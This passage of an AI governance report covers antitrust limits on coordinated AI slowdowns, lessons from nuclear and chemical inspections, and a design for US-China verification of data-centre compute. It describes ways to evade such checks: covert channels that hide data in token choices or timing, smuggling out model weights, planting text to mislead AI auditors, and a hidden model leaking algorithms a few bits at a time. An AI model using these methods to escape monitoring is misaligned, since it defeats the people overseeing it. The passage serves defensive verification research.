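The legal risk depends on the form of the deal. A company that slows down on its own faces little risk because it has made no agreement. Separate contracts with a shared auditor are easier to defend than a direct pact, although one company's failure would still restrict another's output. Clear commitments, notices, checks and penalties make a pact more likely to hold, but Felstead points out that they also help a plaintiff prove that the pact exists and what its terms are.

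Safety may be a poor defense against an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public, but the Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic to AI companies, because a catastrophe would harm people who had never bought anything from them. A company's lawyers would still have to plan for years of litigation and damages of three times the plaintiff's loss.

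Exchanging compute figures without agreeing on a limit is safer, and a court would probably apply the rule of reason. It still carries some risk, because competitors who know one another's plans can coordinate without making an agreement. A sudden rise in Stonebridge's training hours could reveal that a new model was coming, and its inference hours would show how many customers it could serve. Exchanging reports therefore creates more antitrust risk than using a shared auditor who announces only "yes" or "no", though it exposes less code.

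European law is similar. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment", which closely describes a joint slowdown. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines treat competitors' current and future production capacity as particularly sensitive information. An agreement can qualify for an exemption if it promotes technical or economic progress and gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, among other conditions. But under the EU's regulation on joint research, which Felstead quotes, those benefits are expected to come from more research and quicker launches, so companies that agreed to slow down would have to argue that avoiding a catastrophe also counts as progress.

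### Exemptions proposed in 2026

AI companies already face these risks. In September, Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported an antitrust suit alleging that the four companies had coordinated to slow AI development, potentially harming paying subscribers.

AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", suggesting that the companies wanted protection from competitors. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse".

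Antitrust specialists are also wary. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most of a group consulted in November opposed an exemption but wanted government guidance. One cited a long history of industries using safety as an excuse for standards that restricted competition. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Department of Justice tells a company how it would respond to a proposed arrangement. A letter would reassure Larkfield about the department but would not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs. The department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, and in 2026 they opened an inquiry into replacing them.

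A narrower exemption might have better prospects. The Law Reform Institute's draft bill of May 2025 would protect companies that exchange information or assistance to prevent, investigate or reduce risks from frontier models. That could cover compute reports but would not clearly cover a shared cap. Felstead suggests amending a 1993 law, which protects joint research from per se condemnation, to also cover pauses that are transparent, temporary and open to review. That law might already help companies develop power meters or recomputation software together.

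Congress could avoid the problem by imposing the limit itself, since a company that obeys a law is not conspiring with its competitors. Until then, Larkfield's safest legal course is to publish its own audited account and decide alone whether to slow down. If Larkfield slowed down and Stonebridge kept racing, Larkfield would get the worst payoff in the table.

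## What have nuclear and chemical weapons declarations shown?

Governments have checked declarations about nuclear and chemical weapons for decades. Inspectors have usually managed to confirm what a state declared. Finding what it left out has been much harder, and when inspectors did find signs of an omission, the state could refuse to let them in. Rival companies have yet to check one another's computing. AI chips resemble nuclear material in that they can be counted and have few producers, but a chip can switch from permitted to forbidden work in seconds and keeps no trace of that work afterwards.

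### Accounting for nuclear material

States that join the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. Each also signs a safeguards agreement with the IAEA, under which it declares the nuclear material in its peaceful activities and reports later changes. Inspectors compare these reports with each plant's records and measure some of the material themselves. The basic calculation resembles the one for chip-hours:

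material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

Inspectors also seal containers so they can tell whether anyone has opened them, and install cameras to record movements between visits. This way they don't have to measure everything again each time. They test a sample of items and send small amounts of material to laboratories to check that nobody has replaced real fuel with dummies.

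Since no measurement is exact, the IAEA has to decide how much missing material would matter. It uses a "significant quantity", which is roughly enough material that a state might be able to make one bomb. It also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into metal bomb parts.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Goal for detecting a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
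| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The advisers who proposed the first detection goals in 1977 described them as provisional guidelines, not requirements, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. For the most dangerous materials, the goal allows more time than a state would need to make bomb parts. A state that removed 8 kg of plutonium metal the day after an inspection could have them within ten days, about three weeks before the IAEA aimed to detect the removal.

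Large plants are also harder to verify, because the same percentage error covers more material. If a plant handles 800 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, nobody can rule out that 8 kg has gone missing. A verifier who can account for Larkfield's chip-hours only to within 5% has the same problem.

### Iraq: the buildings next door

Before 1991, Iraq's declared sites passed their inspections. Tuwaitha, a research complex south of Baghdad, had hundreds of buildings, but inspectors could enter only four locations there, the former inspector Rich Hooper recalls in *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of interviews by the American national laboratory PNNL. Elsewhere in the complex, Iraq was secretly experimenting with uranium enrichment and plutonium production, Physics Today (1992) reported. The IAEA had no hard information about this work, and national governments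 held what little evidence existed.

After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in the country. On their first mission, in May 1991, they photographed a site called Tarmiya. An American expert recognised the layout of its halls from Oak Ridge, where the United States had enriched uranium during the Second World War. A later team photographed a huge magnet on a truck while Iraqi soldiers shot at them. By the third mission, Iraq had submitted a new declaration describing the enrichment plant.

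In August 1990, after invading Kuwait, Iraq also began a crash program to make a nuclear weapon from declared uranium that was under IAEA safeguards, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium*.

The IAEA learned from Iraq to distinguish correctness from completeness. A declaration is correct if the state has what it listed, and complete if it listed everything. In 1993 the agency began a reform program that led to the Model Additional Protocol in 1997. States that adopt it report more of their nuclear activities, including uranium mining, and give inspectors wider access. An AI agreement would repeat the mistake made at Tuwaitha if it let a verifier into only the halls that Larkfield listed.

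### North Korea: samples that did not match

In May 1992, North Korea submitted its first declaration, reporting some plutonium that it said it had separated from spent reactor fuel in a single campaign in 1990. Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the liquid waste left over from separating it. If both came from the same batch, their mixtures of isotopes (forms of an element with different masses) should have matched each other and the declared history of the fuel. By July the inspectors had found discrepancies, according to the *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993). The waste pointed to plutonium that North Korea had not declared, but the agency could not tell whether the amount was grams or kilograms.

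More samples might have settled the question. American satellite images showed two structures, disguised with trees, that looked like stores for nuclear waste. Inspectors had briefly visited one in September and seen a one-storey building under military control, but they later learned that it had an underground level. When they asked to return and take samples, North Korea refused, saying that the sites were military and that the IAEA was using information from another country.

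In February 1993 the IAEA formally demanded access. North Korea announced in March that it would leave the NPT, and on 1 April the agency's board found it in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council. A decade later, the IAEA still could not confirm North Korea's 1992 declaration, according to its *Report by the Director General*. North Korea tested its first nuclear bomb in 2006.

Laboratory analysis contradicted the declaration within about two months because separating plutonium leaves lasting physical evidence. Training a model leaves no comparable evidence in a chip, so a verifier who examined Larkfield's processors a year later could not learn what they had computed. Any evidence has to come from records, hashes or meter readings made at the time, or from the trained weights, which Larkfield could easily keep on a disk somewhere else.

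More recently, Iran kept inspectors away from the damaged nuclear sites that Israel and the United States had bombed in June 2025. By November, the IAEA had lost "continuity of knowledge" of Iran's enriched uranium, which would make a full account slow and difficult to rebuild, according to Al-Monitor's *Verifying Iran's enriched uranium stock long overdue, IAEA report says* (2025). Iran was still refusing access to the enrichment sites in February 2026, according to Cyprus Mail's *IAEA report says Iran must allow inspections, points at Isfahan* (2026). A similar gap in monitoring AI chips would be worse in one respect, because even if inspectors later found every chip in place, they would not know what the chips had been used for in the meantime.

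### South Africa: fifteen years of records

South Africa secretly built six nuclear bombs, then dismantled them before it signed its safeguards agreement in September 1991. It declared the uranium from the bombs but did not mention the bombs themselves. The IAEA therefore had to work out whether the declared stock was all the enriched uranium the country had ever produced.

Inspectors used about fifteen years of operating records to calculate how much uranium-235 had entered and left the enrichment plants. South Africa had kept these records even though the rules required it to keep them for only five years. They included electricity consumption from 1980 onwards, which helped inspectors test the declared production. In PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, former inspectors describe reconstructing the plant's history with hand calculators. Inspectors also had laboratories in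 several countries date the paper and ink to check that the records had not been forged.

The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) reported apparent discrepancies in the uranium balances but no evidence that the inventory was incomplete. Inspectors had visited a site in the Kalahari Desert, where they found no evidence of nuclear testing and saw a building that the air force said it used as a workshop and for storage. In March 1993, President F. W. de Klerk revealed the weapons program, and the IAEA learned that South Africa had drilled two shafts at that site for nuclear tests it never carried out.

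South Africa's government then let inspectors go anywhere and interview the people who had run the program. After they examined thousands more records, the largest discrepancy shrank substantially. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) concluded that the declared amount of highly enriched uranium was consistent with what the plant could have produced. Some gaps still remained because nobody had recorded how much natural and depleted uranium went into the experimental devices. In its statement for 2010, the IAEA concluded for the first time that all of South Africa's nuclear material was in peaceful use, according to the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*.

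This case is the best precedent for compute accounts because inspectors judged completeness by comparing separate records of production, electricity and stock. It also shows that a nearly complete inventory can omit the most important fact, in this case the material's purpose. Fifteen years of handwritten logs would have been very hard to forge, partly because inspectors can date ink, but a developer could produce fifteen years of computer logs in an afternoon. An AI agreement would therefore need the developer to commit to its logs from the start.

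### Chemical plants and the unused right to challenge

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, covers an industry that, like AI, is mostly civilian. Many chemicals that can go into weapons also go into plastics, medicines or pesticides. Each year, governments declare the sites that work with certain chemicals. In Britain, the energy department, DESNZ, is responsible for this under a 1996 law. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit some of the declared sites.

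These routine inspections are now well established. The OPCW completed its 3,000th industrial inspection in August 2015, according to Diplomat Magazine (2015). It planned 241 a year before the pandemic and 200 a year for 2024 and 2025. Companies with trade secrets have been subject to these inspections for almost three decades, which is encouraging for AI. However, an AI verifier may have to read a developer's code, while a chemical inspector mainly has to establish that a plant isn't making something forbidden and can often do so from its equipment and a few samples.

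The convention provides challenge inspections for suspected cheating elsewhere. Any member can ask the OPCW to inspect any site in another member's territory at short notice. The accused state can protect unrelated secrets but has no right to refuse the inspection, and the OPCW's executive council can stop it only by a three-quarters vote.

No government has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating the convention but did not request one. In April 2018, a week after a chemical attack in the Syrian town of Douma, the United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian sites. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested an inspection instead.

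Governments have some reason not to request an inspection, since a request can expose their intelligence sources, invite a retaliatory request and embarrass them if inspectors find nothing. The right to request one may still deter cheating, but each year without a request makes the threat less believable. An AI agreement could avoid this problem by also sending inspectors to randomly selected undeclared sites, so that a visit would not amount to an accusation.

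### New START: a fixed number of visits

New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia, took effect in February 2011. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The two governments exchanged lists of their weapons and notified each other of changes. For example, each had to report when a heavy bomber left its home country for more than 24 hours. They sent 1,800 notifications in the first year, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New START*.

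New START allowed each side 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at sites with only non-deployed ones (Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance, *New START Treaty Implementation Update*, 2012). At a missile base, the inspectors chose one missile and counted the objects on its nose. The host could cover the objects to hide their design, but the inspectors had to be able to see how many there were (Arms Control Association, *New START at a Glance*). This follows the same logic as sampling committed records, because each side declared the count for every missile before it knew which one the inspectors would choose.

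The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* notes that the rules were so detailed that negotiators even agreed on flashlights and "two rolls of adhesive tape". Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. The detailed rules did not protect the treaty from politics either. In early 2023 Russia suspended its participation, citing American support for Ukraine, and stopped sending data and notifications. The United States then did the same.

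Satellites and other intelligence still provided some information. American officials judged that Russia had not gone far above the limits, though it may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to observe its limits for another year without verification, but the two governments had not agreed to this by then.

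According to *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, the United States has traditionally considered a treaty verifiable if it could detect militarily significant violations in time to respond. New START could meet that standard for a while without on-site inspections because missile silos and submarines are visible from above, and adding enough warheads to matter takes months. Satellites can also find large data centers, but they can't show which model the chips inside are training.

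### Why nobody trusts the warhead detector

New START's inspectors counted covered objects and did not have to prove that each was a warhead. A treaty on dismantling warheads would need that proof, since a state could destroy a dummy and keep the real weapon. Measuring an object's radiation can help identify it but also reveals secrets about its design, so governments have worked since the 1990s on "information barriers", sealed devices that take the measurement and show only a green or red light.

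The host wants to be certain that the device can't store or transmit the measurement, while the inspectors want to be certain that the host hasn't rigged it to show green. The host won't let the inspectors take the device home to examine once it has been near a warhead, and the inspectors have little reason to trust its result if the host has been alone with it beforehand. A modern processor has far too many parts for either side to check them all.

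The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on such devices from 1996 to 2002 and demonstrated prototypes, but never put them into regular use. Physicists at Princeton later tried to avoid modern electronics. In 2014 they proposed detectors that record neutrons without circuits, and in 2019 they described a device built around a 1970s processor. A chip that old is simple enough to examine, and its makers could hardly have planted a flaw for a use nobody had imagined.

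Guarantee processors and network taps for AI need the same two assurances, but a 1970s processor would be far too slow to hash a data center's traffic. One partial remedy is to build many identical devices and let each side pick some at random to dismantle before the rest go into service. This would expose tampering with individual devices but might miss a flaw in the design they share. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) concludes that the foreseeable problems of checking AI chips could become as manageable as those of nuclear arms control, but only after substantial preparation, including developing private, secure and affordable ways to inspect the hardware.

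### How far the comparison holds

The comparison with nuclear material works best for counting chips. Inspectors could begin at the few factories that make AI chips, just as nuclear inspectors can begin at the plants that produce or enrich nuclear material. Counting chips is also easier than measuring plutonium, because chips are separate items, while plutonium can stick to the inside of pipes.

The comparison is weaker for time. If an AI treaty set its significant quantity at 10²⁶ FLOP, reaching it would take 69 million chip-hours at the speed assumed earlier. Larkfield's 100,000 chips would need 29 days, close to the IAEA's one-month goal for plutonium. A developer with 1.7 million H100-equivalents, as many as OpenAI had at the end of 2025, would need less than two days if all its chips could work on one job. Monthly visits would then be too infrequent, and verification would need instruments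 that record continuously.

Governments would also need a way to lower a limit on training compute without negotiating a new treaty. Eight kilograms of plutonium will be as dangerous in twenty years as it is today, but better algorithms keep reducing the computing needed to train a model with a given ability. A limit that was safe when governments agreed to it could be too high a few years later.

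Harack, Trager and colleagues draw a similar distinction in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They judge that AI agreements resembling older ones, such as deals to share chips or knowledge, are about as verifiable as those older agreements. They consider rules about what data centers compute a new kind of problem, and think such rules can't be verified today but could be after about five years of serious effort. They deliberately make pessimistic assumptions, for instance that verification must cover secret military uses of AI, so some agreements could be easier to verify than they expect.

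The nuclear precedent helps least with undoing a violation. South Africa could show that it had given up its bombs by melting them down and letting inspectors see the metal, because the same uranium can't be in two places. If Larkfield trained a forbidden model, it could delete the weights in front of the inspectors and still keep a copy on a few disks.

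## How could rival governments check each other's declarations?

The United States and China could in principle check each other's computing without trusting each other's chips. Devices on a data center's cables would record a fingerprint of everything it sends and receives, and computers made by each side would later rerun a random sample of the work in a sealed room. Nobody has built the complete system, and neither government has announced anything that would require it.

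### The worst case

A regulator checking a domestic company can rely on courts and subpoenas, but a government checking a rival has neither. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper by Cankaya for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), contains the most detailed design for that situation. Cankaya assumes that the developer is in effect a whole country, whose government and AI companies work together to break the agreement in secret. The verifier is assumed to be another such country that wants to steal the weights, code and data it has come to check. Cankaya also assumes that neither side will trust a processor it did not make, even after taking it apart.

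According to Cankaya, the hardest violation to catch is running an approved model for a forbidden purpose, such as a covert influence campaign. A system that could detect this would also detect an unapproved model or a secret training run, but it would need evidence about every job. Cankaya doubts that totals, such as the operations in a training run or the split between training and inference, would be enough to stop secret development, and a VCAD consists of such totals. An auditor inside Larkfield could inspect the jobs behind them, but a foreign government that saw only the totals would have to trust Larkfield.

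The verifier does have one advantage, which is that the cheat wants to stay in the agreement. Cheating does not pay when

chance of being caught × cost of being caught > expected gain

A government that cheats in secret has to get past every check, because a random sample only has to catch it once. It can't keep trying until something works, as a government attacking the system openly could. Cankaya concedes that the secret cheater could rehearse its attacks on a copy of the equipment beforehand.

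The design also depends on physical security. Both sides need to know who enters the data center and what equipment they touch. The verifier also installs sensors to detect hidden radio or sound signals. Inspectors check that the devices are wired correctly, but nobody has to certify the inside of a modern chip.

### One request, from the cable to the verdict

Suppose Larkfield is an American company, the verifier is the Chinese government, and the agreement allows only approved models. A customer sends Larkfield a question.

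1. The question reaches a group of a few hundred chips through a fiber-optic cable, and the answer leaves the same way. A network tap supplied by the Chinese side copies everything that passes. It sees a stream of bytes and cannot tell where one question ends and the next begins.
2. The tap hashes the stream in fixed groups of packets and sends only the hashes out of the building. Larkfield receives a copy of whatever the tap sends. It computes the same hashes from its own records to confirm that nothing else got out.
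3. Larkfield stores the original traffic, along with a list of which hashes belong to which question and answer.
4. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random and sends its choice into a sealed room on Larkfield's site, over a link that carries data only inwards.
5. Larkfield supplies the traffic behind those hashes and the settings needed to repeat the calculation exactly, such as the chip model and the batch size.
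6. At least three small clusters in the room work separately. Larkfield's side trusts one, the Chinese side trusts another, and a third party trusts the last. Each confirms that the traffic matches the hashes, reruns the answer, and checks that the model was an approved one and the use was permitted.
7. The clusters compare their verdicts. If they agree, a short result leaves the room and both governments receive it.

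When the checks find no problems, the result can be just a list of the hashes that passed. The verification system never sends the customer's question, the answer or Larkfield's weights out of the building, even in encrypted form.

The process can also fail in three ways. If Larkfield cannot produce traffic that matches a chosen hash, it fails the check outright. If the rerun gives a different answer, the two sides have to investigate, because Larkfield may have lied about the job, someone may have recorded a setting wrongly, or a machine may have malfunctioned. If the clusters disagree with one another, no result leaves the room. A dishonest Chinese cluster could disagree on purpose to leak one bit of information about what it had seen, so the governments would agree in advance on how many such disagreements to tolerate.

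Confirming that a model was on the approved list is mechanical, but deciding whether a conversation was part of an influence campaign takes judgement. Cankaya would give that work to AI systems inside the room. In an existing prototype, an AI auditor reads private files and can answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". A developer might plant text in the records to mislead the auditor, and it is not yet clear how well these auditors would resist. But the two sides could re-examine old records with better software, so a cheat would also have to escape detection by future tools.

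### Why glass can replace a shared chip

A chip that both governments trusted would make checking declarations much simpler, but Cankaya advises the field to largely give up on one. Researchers have shown that a factory can sabotage a processor by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, without adding or moving any components, and even an electron microscope would be unlikely to reveal the change. The long search for a trusted warhead detector also gives little reason for optimism.

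An optical splitter is much simpler. In the most basic kind, a manufacturer fuses two glass fibers together so that light entering one comes out of both. It contains no circuits or software, so an inspector can examine it under a microscope, and either side can pull one out without warning and send it to a laboratory. With splitters in the right places, each government can watch what the other's devices do instead of trusting them.

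| Part | Whose device it is | How the other side checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Network tap | Verifier's | The developer recomputes every hash that it sends |
| Relay for outgoing hashes | Developer's | The verifier compares what went in with what came out |
| One-way link into the room | Shared | The developer watches for any light travelling outwards |
| Checking clusters | One for each side and one for a third party | The clusters compare verdicts before anything leaves |
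| Glass splitters | Shared | Both sides inspect them |

The relay is necessary because the tap could send correct hashes and still hide a message in the timing or color of its light pulses. Larkfield's relay turns the light into an electrical signal and then into new light, which it sends on its own schedule, removing the hidden pattern. The relay also lets Larkfield alter the outgoing hashes, so another splitter returns a copy of the outgoing signal to the tap for comparison.

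The three clusters protect the room in a similar way, since they come from different supply chains and share as little code as possible, which makes it unlikely that one flaw affects them all. Both governments may be unable to make a chip at home that is both trustworthy and fast enough to rerun a large model. Cankaya proposes putting a small, simple device in charge of a fast commercial chip that nobody trusts. The device gives the chip the inputs but withholds the answer Larkfield claims to have produced, then compares the two answers itself, so a sabotaged chip would lack the information it needs to fake a match.

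The room is the most sensitive place in the design because the verifier's own cluster handles Larkfield's weights and customers' messages there. Cankaya warns that a leak of only a few bits could matter. But the equipment might fit into three server racks, which guards can watch much more closely than a data center.

Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually make the room unnecessary. Lawfare published an argument that such methods would let the United States and China check compliance with an AI treaty without revealing their secrets. Cankaya treats these proofs as a second plan, to adopt when they are ready. He would limit the computation they require by proving only a random sample, as described earlier.

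### A gateway for the whole cluster

The Oxford paper by Cankaya and colleagues on fingerprinting cluster traffic describes the tap in more detail. Their gateway sits on the connection between the data center and the outside world, and it blocks ways of hiding information that hashing leaves open. For example, the sender can freely choose some of the numbers in network messages, and Larkfield could use them as a code. The gateway overwrites these numbers with random values that neither side controls. To generate the values, each government's device commits to a number, both devices then reveal their numbers, and the gateway combines them. The gateway also holds messages briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that their timing carries much less information.

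Storing all the traffic is affordable. Cankaya and colleagues consider a site with 100,000 chips, as many as Larkfield has, each producing 2,000 tokens a second. They assume that every token travels separately in about 200 bytes of packaging. On these assumptions, Larkfield would have to keep 1,260 petabytes a year, on hard drives costing about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data center. Compressing the records or sending several tokens together could reduce the amount of storage needed by a factor of a hundred or more.

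Sending tokens together would also protect customers. A language model chooses from perhaps 200,000 possible tokens, so a verifier holding the hash of a single token could try them all in an instant. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that one specialised chip could work out any meaningful sequence of fewer than seven tokens within a month, and they suggest sending at least ten at a time.

The largest remaining leak is in the answers. If the verifier accepts reruns that match only approximately, a dishonest developer can hide about a tenth of a bit in each token by choosing between near-equal words. On a cluster of 200,000 busy chips, this adds up to 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. The exact reruns described earlier would close most of this gap. A developer that faked hardware failures to send signals could hide only about a kilobit a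 day, so smuggling out the same model would take more than 20 million years.

Other ways of getting data out, such as a hidden transmitter or a signal on the power line, are harder to block because they bypass the gateway. Cankaya would use filters and jammers to keep such leaks below a few kilobits a second rather than try to eliminate them. At one kilobit a second, leaking a terabyte would take about 250 years, but leaking a 500-character algorithm would take four seconds.

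The gateway also leaves secret work possible, because it only stops results from getting out. Larkfield could train a forbidden model and keep it inside the building, where the model might design better algorithms and send them out a few bits at a time. To catch this, the verifier would have to compare how much work the records show with how much the chips could have done. The verifier could also fill the chips' memory with random data and demand pieces of it back at short notice, since a chip whose memory is full has no room for a hidden model. Cankaya estimates that filling the working memory of a group of chips would take tens of minutes, and filling its disks hours.

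Training is harder to monitor than inference. In inference, a few hundred chips can answer a customer on their own, and little besides questions and answers crosses the cable. A large training run connects the whole cluster, so the verifier has to either treat the cluster as one unit or tap the far heavier traffic between chips and record only a random part of it. The engineering firm Amodo is testing whether glass splitters work reliably at the speeds of that traffic.

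### Costs and open questions

Cankaya expects governments and companies to accept the system only if it costs less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. It should take weeks or months to install and use parts that factories already make. If Larkfield's chips and servers had cost $4 billion, the limits would be $400 million and $40 million. Hard drives to store a year of uncompressed traffic would cost more than half of the $40 million.

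Nobody has yet measured a complete system against these targets. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team could build a demonstration gateway in a few months, and that the parts would cost less than the engineers' time. Their software simulation handled only 39 megabits a second. Other researchers have built devices that clean up traffic at 100 gigabits a second, but never for two sides that both distrust the device.

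Cankaya published the design partly to invite corrections, and leaves several questions to specialists:

- How much secret computing would be enough to defeat the purpose of an agreement?
- What else flows through a data center's cables? The cost estimate for the taps assumes that total traffic is at most about a hundred times the volume of questions and answers.
- Should every data center have its own sealed room? More rooms mean more places that could leak, but sharing a room means sending sensitive data out of the building.
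- How can the two sides install and power the taps without giving either a chance to tamper with them?

The design does not cover undeclared data centers. A government with a large secret site could pass every check at its declared ones, so the system is worth building only alongside the tracing and searching described earlier.

Verification would also have to work on Chinese chips. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that China was ordering few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chips it can buy under licence, while it tried to build its own industry (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). A network tap works the same way with any chip, but an exact rerun has to reproduce the original chip's rounding. Cankaya's imitation of this rounding covers four Nvidia chips, and someone would have to do the same work for Huawei's.

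### Who would run the checks?

Harack and colleagues propose a similar combination. Each data center would have simple, purpose-built devices, and the confidential checks would run in one data center that both sides have verified. Either version needs an institution to choose the samples, receive the results and settle disputes. The main candidates are the two governments, a neutral country or agency, and an international body.

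Reciprocal inspection would be the quickest to arrange because only two governments have to agree. Each would rely on its own inspectors and machines, so neither would have to trust an outsider. But each would admit the country best able to exploit its secrets, and a single failure of the sealed room could be disastrous. There would also be no neutral party to settle disputes, so if the Chinese and American clusters produced different results for Larkfield, each government would blame the other's machine. Either government could also suspend its participation, as Russia did with New START, and the checks would stop immediately.

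A neutral country could supply the third cluster. This would show which cluster's result differed from the other two, though it would not automatically settle a dispute. Larkfield would probably prefer neutral inspectors to Chinese ones, but a small country would struggle to keep what they learned secret from two of the world's most capable intelligence services. Finding a neutral country is the harder problem, because most candidates depend on the United States or China for trade, chips or defence. The arrangement would take longer to set up than reciprocal inspection, but a host country with some technical expertise could manage it without a new treaty organisation.

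An international body would be the slowest option. Even the IAEA, which already existed, needed four years to agree on the Model Additional Protocol after it began its reforms following Iraq. A new AI agency would first need a treaty, a budget and trained staff. It would also employ people from many countries, any of whom could leak information. However, it could inspect data centers in places such as Malaysia or the Gulf, where an agreement between Washington and Beijing gives nobody a right of entry. China is already familiar with international inspectors. *Local detours on a narrow path* points out that the IAEA inspects civil nuclear sites there alongside two Chinese agencies. But the IAEA inspects only the sites that China has volunteered, because China, like the United States, is a recognised nuclear-weapon state.

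The choice of institution matters less for secrecy if checks happen in the sealed room, because an institution that receives only short verdicts has little to leak. The choice is then mostly between speed and reach. The two governments could start with reciprocal checks and put a third party's cluster in the room from the beginning, since agreeing on a referee is easier before a dispute than during one. An international body could take over later, starting with the chip registry, which has to cover every country and exposes far less than a check on workloads.

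### Do the Gulf licences already work this way?

American export licences are the closest existing practice to outside verification of data centers abroad. In 2024 the US Department of Commerce created a scheme that lets foreign data centers qualify in advance to buy AI chips if they meet security standards, keep records and accept on-site reviews by American officials. In November 2025 the department authorised sales to G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips if it met security and reporting requirements, which the announcement did not specify.

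These conditions are meant to keep chips and computing time away from China. An official can check most of this by counting the racks and reading the customer list, without knowing which model a chip was training. Such inspections can help find missing chips, but they don't verify workloads. The relationship is also one-sided. The Gulf companies accept American reviewers because they want more American chips, whereas neither China nor the United States has such leverage over the other.

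American rules may be moving closer to checks on how chips are used. On 16 November 2026, the department again tightened China's access to advanced chips, this time including those in overseas data centers that rent computing to Chinese customers, according to AsiaOne. To enforce that, someone has to identify the real customer behind each rental.

The Gulf licences therefore set conditions on sales and are not an example of rivals verifying each other's computing, but they could still be useful for trials. A Gulf operator waiting for its next shipment has good reason to let engineers fit network taps in one of its data halls, and a failure there would cause far less trouble than one inside an American or Chinese laboratory.

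### Proposals for the United States and China

On 24 November 2026, twelve Chinese and Western researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which discusses how governments could turn broad goals into concrete, checkable claims. The researchers describe oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification as three approaches that could complement one another. Of the methods covered so far, auditors and inspectors would fall under oversight, zero-knowledge proofs under proof, and network taps and power meters under infrastructure. The mechanisms differ in maturity, and the researchers say that practical arrangements will need more research, more testing and the involvement of public authorities and industry.

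Oversight is the easiest place to start. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists China, the EU and the United States among the places with laws or initiatives under which official bodies audit AI systems and developers report what those systems can do. But *Local detours on a narrow path* warns that Chinese regulators may lack the independence or power to apply even national law consistently. An American government would therefore want some evidence that did not come through those regulators, and proof and infrastructure would provide it.

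Engineers also need to know which claims governments care about most. A machine can check whether a data center is serving the model that passed certain tests, but not whether humans stay in control. Amodo, which is building some of the tools, has asked companies and governments to set priorities, because some tools can support several rules and others only one.

The AI Futures Project's Plan A would be demanding to verify. The United States and China would hold back progress in AI software while both kept building data centers. A verifier would have to tell forbidden research from ordinary use on millions of busy chips in a rival country, rather than just check that chips were switched off. Experts have not yet agreed how to make that distinction even within a single company. The verifier would also have to keep up with construction, although engineers could fit taps more cheaply while a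 data center was being built than after it had opened. Cankaya's design, which collects evidence about every job, suits Plan A better than checks on totals do. An agreement to stop large training runs altogether would require much less of a verifier.

### What the two governments have agreed

The official talks are far more modest. They grew out of the May 2026 summit in Beijing between Presidents Trump and Xi, according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. The first AI dialogue took place in September as part of a round of trade talks (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). Bessent proposed there that each country warn the other about serious AI incidents. Stanciuc reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) that the proposal left out export controls on chips.

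Later that month, during Xi's state visit to the United States, the two governments agreed to set up the dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents, and planned another round for November (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026)). By 17 November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Bessent has said the dialogue will also let the two sides compare how they test advanced models before release. The dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development (ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026)).

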